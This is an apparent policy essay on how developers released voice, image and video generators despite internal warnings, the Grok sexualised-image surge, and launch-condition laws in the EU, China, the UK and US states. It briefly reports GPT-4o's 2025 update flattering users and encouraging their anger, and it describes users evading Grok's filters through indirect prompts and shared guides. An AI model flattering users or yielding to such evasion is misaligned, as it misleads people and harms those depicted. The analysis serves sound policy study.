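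In December 2023 Meta let the public try Audiobox, a successor to Voicebox. Anyone who wanted to copy a voice had to read aloud a sentence that changed every few seconds, which made it hard to use an old recording of somebody else. Audiobox also put an inaudible watermark on its output. Meta had apparently worked on the danger it named in June, but it has not said who raised it or whether anyone had wanted to release Voicebox.

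OpenAI's Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, is a rarer case in which a dated earlier release plan has been reported. According to a draft announcement that TechCrunch described in March 2025, OpenAI had intended to offer the tool to as many as 100 trusted developers on 7 March 2024, before a wider launch. It postponed the developer release shortly before that date. On 29 March it announced a preview for a small group of partners and said it would not release the tool widely yet because of the risks, especially in an election year.

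That satisfies two of the four conditions, since there was a plan and the release differed from it. The reviewers' recommendations are still unknown. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators, and it already sold speech in preset voices, which was enough for many customers. The reduction was also smaller than it sounds, from up to 100 chosen developers to a handful of partners. The limit's duration is more impressive, since at the end of 2025 OpenAI was still offering custom voices only to selected customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker's consent.

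OpenAI's restraint kept its own tool from being used in frauds, but it can't have made cloning much harder to get, because people who wanted to clone a voice without permission could use other companies' products. In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice cloner to the public, and within days users had made fake recordings of celebrities reading racist texts. The company then limited cloning to paying customers. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed.

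### Images: limits that developers soon lifted

Google's researchers described the image generator Imagen in May 2022 and said they would not release its code or a public demonstration. They were concerned that people could misuse the tool and that its training data, taken from the web, included pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The second reason is specific enough to be convincing, because a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to volunteer it. But Google also had a reputation to protect and no product that needed Imagen, so the researchers' concerns may only partly explain the decision.

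Google then released Imagen slowly. In November 2022 people could use it to design a toy city or dress up a monster. Business customers got a fuller version in 2023, and the public in many countries got one in February 2024. Three weeks later Google stopped its chatbot from generating pictures of people because it had produced absurd images, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Despite almost two years of caution about Imagen, Google had not adequately tested how the product it launched would behave.

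Reviewers of DALL-E 2 got part of what they wanted. OpenAI gave the tool to a few hundred people in April 2022, after removing many violent and sexual pictures from the training data, and did not let them share realistic faces. Maarten Sap, one of the outside testers, told Wired that the testers had found enough risks that perhaps the tool should not generate people or anything photorealistic. OpenAI did not go that far, and by the end of September 2022 it had abolished the waiting list and let users upload and edit photographs of faces, saying that its filters had improved.

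### Sora: a closure that reviewers did not cause

OpenAI showed Sora to the public in February 2024 and released it to paying subscribers that December. We can't tell from Weil's explanation how much of the ten-month wait was due to safety. The limits at launch are better evidence of the role safety played. At first OpenAI let only a small share of subscribers upload pictures of people, although many others wanted to and the restriction saved little computing power.

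OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with a video-sharing app. Users needed an invitation, could not upload photorealistic pictures of people, and could appear in a video only if they had recorded themselves and given permission. OpenAI's system card presented these limits as protection against the misuse of people's likenesses. The permission rule did not protect the dead, however, and in October OpenAI stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. OpenAI also let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners objected, but began to reverse that policy within days of the launch. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that researchers also found videos on the app that seemed to show minors in sexualised clothing or positions.

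OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the last day developers could use Sora in their own products, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power. A Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* said OpenAI would move the resources to more profitable work.

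Nothing in these accounts suggests that internal reviewers had anything to do with Sora's closure. The closure also came too late to undo the app's effects on what people believe. In remarks published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS objected that Sora had made people used to doubting what they saw, and warned that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone".

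### What rivals' releases did to the limits

On 22 August 2022, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ran on a home computer with a good graphics card. Anyone with a little programming knowledge could switch off its filter for sexual images. DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list and a ban on uploading faces, and Google was still withholding Imagen.

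OpenAI lifted both of its restrictions within six weeks. The timing suggests that competition hurried the company, but it had already begun inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, a month before Stable Diffusion came out, so it might have opened DALL-E 2 that autumn anyway. Google kept Imagen from the public for well over another year, and began offering it to businesses only after ChatGPT's success had led Google to plan faster reviews.

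Stability AI found it hard to tighten its image model, Stable Diffusion, after publishing it. In November 2022 it released a second version, having removed most sexual images from the training data. Users complained that the new model drew people badly. Two weeks later the company released another version with a looser filter, and anybody could still use the original. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. The forum's users mostly discussed Stable Diffusion.

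Competition has not removed every limit. OpenAI kept Voice Engine restricted long after ElevenLabs began selling voice cloning. Voice tools may differ from photo editors because most people who want synthetic speech are happy with a preset voice, whereas people who want a photo editor usually want to edit photographs of people. Restricting those edits therefore loses the developer far more customers than restricting voice cloning.

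Image tools are generally becoming less restricted, and the image generator that OpenAI launched in March 2025 no longer tried to block images of every public figure. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, said that guardrails on realistic images of real people were coming down as companies tried to show that their user numbers were growing (quoted in Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*).

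Restrictions can be useful even when people can get the same thing elsewhere. Apps for undressing people in photographs had existed since 2019, but X still made a very large difference when it added another image editor.

### Grok: warnings without a change

xAI loosened its rules on sexual content during 2025, according to former employees who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. In the spring it asked the staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would see such material, and by summer the old protocol had gone. A person who worked on the image generator was told that it was fine to label AI-made nudes. This person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

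Elon Musk wanted Grok to catch up with ChatGPT and was promoting a new measure of success called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. In August, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reported.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One problem was that X found most child abuse imagery by comparing pictures with a database of known images, which would not contain newly generated ones. Staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Gold adds that The Information had reported similar worries among X's staff in November 2025, before the surge. At least some of the accounts therefore do not depend on hindsight.

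Outsiders had complained too. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok complying with requests to undress women in photographs got more than 27 million views. On 15 August a coalition of fifteen groups asked authorities to investigate xAI's image and video generator, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). The tool was then in a separate app, which made it harder to use photographs of real people.

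Few people at xAI could act on any of this. Its AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team was mainly supposed to prevent disasters such as cyberattacks, so even a larger team might not have examined a photo editor. A source told Gold that Musk held a meeting shortly before the surge at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. Three senior people who worked on safety and Grok's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

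That month xAI added its editing tools to X for everyone with an account. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

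### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group sampled 20,000 images at random from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI system helped classify the images, and people checked the results. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

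By that definition, 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which extrapolates to about 3 million in all. The CCDH's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 101 of them as showing "likely" children, which extrapolates to 23,338. A spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* was similarly careful, saying the images "appear to depict children".

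Because the second figure is based on only 101 pictures, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could widen that range. The 3 million estimate is statistically firmer, but it is not a count of victims. Particle News notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented. Some adult performers asked Grok for pictures of themselves, and many pictures may show the same person. The figure also leaves out anything users made privately in Grok's own app.

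Other researchers found a similar pattern. Conger and colleagues used two AI models and manual checks on 525,000 images, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posts contained sexualised images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is higher than the CCDH's figure of about 0.5%, but Bouchaud's includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual images.

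For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told Conger and colleagues that earlier undressing tools were never as widely distributed or as easy to use as Grok. An assessor who had forecast that 1% of requests would be for sexualised images, and prepared for ten times as many, would still have greatly underestimated the number.

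### The later limits and what still got through

On 8 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This cut the number of images sharply, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in images, and the web version still did so for free, according to Futurism. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. But X promised to block the creation of such images only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

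Journalists soon tested the new limits. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X now ignored most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual images in private. The Verge found that the chatbot still undressed men, according to Knobloch's *Media report*. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of apparent children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

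Five months later, the limits still did not work reliably. In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website, including some of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Users had learned to describe a scene indirectly instead of asking for nudity, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly. Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence by then that the new safeguards worked. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from the tool shortly before the state sued in November 2026.

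The company denies that it chose this outcome. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero", and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. SpaceX Super Intelligence, as xAI is now called, blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened its protections, according to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users. New Mexico, which sued on 1 December, says that employees, testers and users had all given warnings, but its announcement gives no dates for them (Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026)). No court has ruled on these claims.

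On the public evidence, the warnings did not change the launch. Most of that evidence comes from anonymous former employees, and the messages they describe are not public, so a court may still learn that xAI adopted some safeguard because of the warnings. The January limits don't show that internal review worked, because public outcry and investigations in several countries were enough to explain them. xAI also had the means to act earlier. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can scan a photograph for children and make the system more cautious, though this slows responses and causes some requests to be wrongly refused.

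xAI did have a commercial reason not to pay that price. Daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. The bill came later. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI, told investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including those over Grok.

### When testers only have a feeling

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of ignoring its own testers. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Automated tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The problem was flattery, which the testers had not specifically named and OpenAI had no test for.

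OpenAI went ahead and finished the rollout on 25 April. The new version praised foolish ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and wrote in early May that launching it had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when those problems are hard to measure.

At both companies, evidence that users wanted a product outweighed some people's unease about it. OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression to set against good test results, so a reasonable executive could have decided either way, and better forecasting might have helped. X already had an accurate forecast from its staff, who reportedly named the harm, the likely victims and the reason the filters would miss it.

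OpenAI could also repair its mistake more easily than X could. Restoring the previous version stopped the flattery, though it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice. If X had switched off Grok's editor on 3 January, millions of pictures would still have been in circulation.

### What reviewers usually achieve

Filters seem to be the change reviewers can get most easily. A filter doesn't delay the launch, and it annoys only the users whose requests it refuses. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Sora and Sora 2 all had filters. But developers can loosen a filter as quietly as they added it, and few users will notice unless they test it.

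Limits on who may use a tool are more visible, reduce sales more and tend to be temporary. GPT-2, DALL-E 2, Imagen, Voicebox and Sora all reached a wider public, in some form, between about six and 21 months after their developers first held them back. Sometimes the developer used the time well, as Meta did with its changing sentences, but the delay to Imagen did not prevent an embarrassing launch.

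The limits on voice cloning lasted longest. Microsoft can keep its conditions and still sell the product, because customers who have the speaker's permission can meet them. A waiting list, by contrast, turns away honest and dishonest customers alike, and pressure to abolish it grows as more people join. Reviewers who want a restriction to last should probably ask for a check that honest users can pass.

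Hardly any public evidence shows reviewers permanently stopping a finished product. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had no plans to turn VALL-E 2, a research system that copied voices from a few seconds of speech, into a product, but it was already selling similar voice cloning to approved customers. Sora is the only tool in the table that its developer has withdrawn completely, and OpenAI did that to save money and computing power. Reviewers may have stopped other products privately, but only an auditor with access to the companies' files could confirm it.

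## Making safeguards or official approval a condition of launch

Staff reportedly warned X's management about Grok's photo editor, and the company launched it anyway. A law can limit that choice. The EU now bans image tools that lack adequate safeguards against sexual images of real people. China makes many providers pass an official assessment and register before the public can use their services. The UK has changed its criminal law so that outside bodies can test models for child sexual abuse imagery.

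### The EU ban on nudification systems

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It was introduced by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had not proposed a ban. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added a version in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Commenting on a draft, Belgium told the Council that the aim was "adequate ex-ante protection", meaning protection before the harm occurs.

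The new text forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules in either of two situations:

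- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The rule on intended purpose covers undressing apps, while the rule on foreseeable outcomes can cover a general photo editor or chatbot, even if its developer never wanted anyone to use it to make fake nude images.

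The regulation's introductory notes list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider whose system is meant to make nude pictures of consenting people needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

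Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. A site that digitally undresses people in photos and has a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, so an order to take the product off the market may deter its owner more than the fine.

The ban does not cover realistic pictures of a partly undressed person if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok pictures in the scandal that prompted the ban showed women in bikinis or underwear. A developer could comply by blocking full nudity while still allowing pictures of people in bikinis.

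The ban probably doesn't reach most individual users either, although Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that private individuals may no longer use AI to make such images. The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A pupil who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph would normally fall under national criminal law instead.

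### Foresight without a report

The ban does not require a provider to write an assessment or send one to a regulator. But a company that wants to know whether its photo editor is legal has to do much of the same work. It must work out what users will try, test whether they can do it repeatedly, and compare its safeguards with the best available. It also has a reason to keep the results, because the word "demonstrably" means it may have to show them to a regulator later.

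The word "foreseeable" means that a company cannot avoid responsibility by failing to look for risks. Regulators will ask what a competent provider would have expected, and after Grok, no provider can easily claim that it did not expect sexual images of strangers. Under the DSA, by contrast, X could describe AI-made images as content that users brought to its platform from elsewhere, and the Commission then had to argue about the quality of the report.

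A ban may also be easier to enforce. A regulator can start checking a photo editor by trying to make the banned image with it. The Commission opened its case on X's risk assessments on 26 January 2026 and had still not decided it when the ban took effect, although EU legislators had drafted, negotiated and adopted the ban in that time.

The ban is simple because it is narrow. A provider has to foresee only these two harms and need not estimate how many people its tool will hurt. The ban does not cover voice fraud, forged receipts or illustrators' lost income. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for voice cloning, requiring reasonable and adequate checks that a speaker has consented. They could hardly ban image generators that foreseeably reduce illustrators' earnings, because the tools have that effect when they work well. Such effects still need to be assessed.

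The ban also sets a condition for launch, but without requiring official approval first. The provider judges its own safeguards and can launch the same day. An official may disagree months later, when the pictures already exist.

### Enforcement in the first days

National authorities will handle most enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

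The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns the week before about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Belgium had supported the ban in the negotiations. Koever's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) reports that Germany's network regulator, which supervises the AI Act there, has received more than 40 new posts for its tasks.

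Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main concession to the law seemed to be a box or pop-up where users confirm they have consent.

To avoid undressing a real person, the investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since the person did not exist, the test does not prove that any site broke the ban. But nobody could have consented on that person's behalf, and no site detected this. Most of these sites advertise what they do, so a regulator could easily show their intended purpose.

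A test on a single morning can't show whether enforcement will work. On the same day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, under the Digital Services Act, what they do to keep undressing apps off their services. This may achieve more than pursuing each site, because app stores are often the main way people find these apps.

### China: assessment and registration

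China has gone furthest in requiring official review of generative tools before they reach the public. Its rules on "deep synthesis" (face swapping, voice imitation and other synthetic media) took effect in January 2023, and its Interim Measures on generative AI followed that August. Both apply their strictest duties to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase is vague, but in practice it covers most chatbots and image tools open to the public. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to register it.

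Under China's deep synthesis rules, a provider can register its algorithm after launch, but must do so within ten working days of offering the service. A tool that edits faces or voices also needs a security assessment, and the provider must prompt users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. Under the generative AI measures, providers in practice complete a security assessment and registration before opening to the public. Officials test the model as part of this registration and can hold it back, although the Chinese word for the process suggests a simple filing.

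A technical standard published in February 2024 sets out what providers must check. It lists 31 risks, grouped under the violation of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services. The rights include privacy and control over one's own likeness, so the standard could in principle protect a stranger in an uploaded photograph. Some of the pass marks are very precise:

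| What the provider tests | Minimum test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A manual sample of 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Generated content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

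The last row describes a good requirement that few Western developers have to follow. It counts excessive refusal as a failure, so a provider cannot pass by blocking everything. But a service can meet the standard even if one answer in ten is unacceptable, which would be far too many if the answers were sexual images of real people.

A registration system can process many products. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It had also listed over 1,400 deep synthesis algorithms by June 2024.

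Much less is known about refusals, because the regulator publishes only the services that pass. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the press in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect. Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product, but several rivals opened theirs the same day, so official clearance probably determined the date.

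The system also serves political censorship. The generative AI measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity, and asking about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings is an obvious way to test a model's compliance. Officials use the same procedure to protect people from fraud and to shield the Communist Party from criticism, and outsiders can't tell which purpose was behind a given product's delay.

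The registration figures also do not show that requiring registration reduces harm. The regulator said that in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The campaign's targets included unregistered services and tools for digitally undressing people or cloning their voices without consent. Many harmful tools had evidently reached the public without being registered.

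### The UK: permission to test

Making child sexual abuse imagery is a serious crime in the UK, even for someone who is testing an image model and deletes the image immediately. Developers could therefore only test indirectly whether a model can produce such imagery, for example by checking separately whether it could depict children and whether it could produce adult pornography.

In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out this testing. It said the change would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The provision became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The act leaves the conditions for testing to ministers' regulations, so its passage alone did not authorise anyone to start. The act also creates an offence of possessing or supplying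 an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse imagery.

The testing provision allows developers to have their models tested but does not require it. A company can refuse to give a charity its unreleased model, and can launch a model that has failed testing. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal in 2025 but argued that testing should be compulsory. Its argument has merit because voluntary testing, like constructive technology assessment, mostly attracts careful developers.

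Even so, a ban on foreseeable outcomes works badly if nobody may lawfully test for them. The EU regulation partly deals with this. Its introductory notes treat red teaming to check compliance as a legitimate reason to produce abuse material, where national law provides a defence. For adult images, Mantzarlis similarly suggests a protected way to test sites with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose. The best arrangement would combine the two jurisdictions' ideas by making adequate safeguards compulsory and letting authorised testers measure them before launch.

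### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed the best-known laws on advanced AI, but these do little about generative media. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

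The act took effect during the surge of sexualised Grok pictures but did not apply to it, because digitally undressing thousands of women one at a time is not the kind of single incident that the act describes. Many image and voice models also fall far below the act's computing-power threshold for a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. The bill that the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped that condition of launch but kept the publication duties. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's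 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws can still make a developer's promises enforceable, since a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it can face penalties. A state could do the same for generative media by requiring developers to publish a framework on intimate imagery and impersonation, with auditors to check it. But the developer would still decide how much harm is acceptable.

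| | Condition of launch | Who decides whether the developer has met it | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Adequate safeguards | The developer at first, then regulators and courts | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material |
| China | Security assessment and registration | The internet regulator | Political content, discrimination, infringement of rights |
| UK testing | None, since testing is voluntary | The developer | Child sexual abuse material; also extreme pornography and intimate images |
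| US state laws | Published framework | Mostly the developer, with auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Catastrophes |

### Free speech

A rule that makes people get official permission before they publish is a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. A censor can suppress lawful speech by delaying a decision, and the public never learns what it missed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor had to prove that a film was unlawful, decide quickly, and get a prompt ruling from a court.

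One possible defence, that launch conditions apply to a tool and leave users free to publish what they like, is only partly convincing. If a regulator keeps a video generator off the market, nobody can make satire with it. Developers may also remove lawful uses to be sure of approval, as Chinese companies do by making their chatbots avoid politics.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU make a narrower case. In their notes, they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression, but call the interference justified because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not agreed. Even rude cartoons remain legal, but a realistic nude picture of a government minister is banned, even as satire. This is a real restriction on satirists, though they have many other ways to mock a minister.

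The case for a launch condition depends mainly on whether officials can recognise the harm without judging an opinion. They can usually tell whether a picture shows a real person's genitals or whether a speaker agreed to have their voice copied, but deciding whether a video "misleads voters" often depends on politics. A launch condition covering election content would give a government power over its critics, to prevent a harm that forecasters have tended to overestimate. For harms that officials can define clearly, *Freedman* provides a reasonable model, in which the regulator has to prove its case, meet a deadline and defend its decision in court.

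### Delay and the advantage of large firms

A start-up with six months' money cannot wait months for approval the way a company with a hundred lawyers can, even if the start-up's product is safer. Requiring approval can therefore protect the large firms that the public worries about most. Koever reports that civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch raised a related concern about the EU ban. They feared that making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse would harm open research and let a few big companies keep the market.

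Sparing firms from repeating the same work is better than exempting small firms, because an app that digitally undresses people needs only a few staff. In China, a company that builds an app on a registered model can use a simpler procedure with its local regulator, and companies had done so for 105 apps and functions by the end of 2024. A European regulator could similarly publish free tests so that start-ups would not have to design their own.

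The EU ban doesn't make providers wait for official approval, which is a big advantage for a product that takes six weeks to build. A small provider may still have to pay for legal advice about what counts as adequate safeguards, and legal uncertainty can delay a launch almost as much as an approval process can.

### Lost benefits

Every safeguard blocks some harmless requests, and a developer facing a fine of 7% of turnover will probably filter more aggressively than one facing only bad publicity.

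Safeguards against generating intimate images are easy to defend, because few people lose anything of value when a tool can't be used to undress a stranger in a photo. The likely losers have unusual but legitimate needs. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but asked legislators to spare legitimate uses. The final text leaves room for medical simulations, virtual fitting rooms and artistic nudes that don't show a real person realistically.

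The objection is much stronger against a general licence for every image generator. Most uses are harmless, so the licence would mostly delay harmless pictures. A law should therefore require official approval only for capabilities with a high expected harm. It should also require tests for wrongful refusals as well as dangerous failures, as the Chinese standard does.

### Open weights and foreign sites

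Launch conditions can also miss the people who misuse a model. Someone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it to undress people in photographs, and run it from a country that ignores EU law. At least two of the sites in the December test sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes with open weights. Alibaba's Qwen chatbot went through Chinese registration in 2023, but registration covers services offered to the public in mainland China and gives officials no control over what people elsewhere do with downloaded files.

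Under the EU ban, Koever explains, someone who removes an open model's safeguards has created a new system and is liable for it. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems. But Alexandersson points out that it is less clear whether publishing model weights alone counts as supplying a system. If it doesn't, a developer could publish a model that people will foreseeably use to generate fake nudes of others, and leave someone else to build the website. The final guidelines should address this case.

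*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. About one in six of the women was depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The association was often indirect. Eight members appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online, while pages about 22 members put a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait. Such "gateway" pages do not run an AI system, so a ban on AI systems may not cover them. The researchers want the ban to include these pages, and want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to take more responsibility.

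This would make foreign sites harder to find and less profitable, because even an offshore site needs ways to reach customers and collect payment. Mantzarlis found that the undressing sites still relied on services from Cloudflare and Google. The approach would not remove the models from people's own computers.

Michael McNamara, who co-led the Parliament's work on the law, said of the abuse that "we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That is too optimistic while copies of the models circulate freely, but the ban can still prevent a lot of harm by keeping undressing tools out of popular products. Grok multiplied the harm by putting one inside a popular network, and most people won't install a model or search for an offshore site to humiliate someone.

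### How good is good enough

Providers had to comply with the EU ban before anyone had told them exactly what "reasonable and adequate" means. The European Commission published draft guidelines only when the ban began, and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. Courts will make the final decision on what the phrase means, probably years later.

One argument for loose wording is that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date, and a developer could install everything on it without checking whether the tool was safe. A standard tied to the state of the art rises as the best companies improve. It also prevents a provider from claiming that having a filter is enough, however weak the filter is.

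China sets exact pass marks, but the content that providers must avoid depends partly on what officials object to, as the Hangzhou company discovered. The EU has defined the harm precisely but has not specified the level of performance it requires. Its approach is safer for free speech, and it is easier to fix because the Commission can add numbers to its guidelines without reopening the law.

Setting a maximum failure rate is hard because users can keep trying. At the 1.09% failure rate of OpenAI's better Images 2.5 model, a user would have an even chance of getting past the safeguards within 64 independent attempts, which would take an evening. If the system suspended the account after five attempts, the chance would be about 5%.

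The test in the guidelines should therefore measure what a persistent user can achieve, including with several accounts, rather than how often a single request fails. The guidelines could specify how many attempts a tester gets for each photograph, what success rate is too high, and how soon the provider must repeat the test after changing a filter. A developer could then find out before launch whether its editor was likely to be legal, and a regulator could run the same test soon afterwards.
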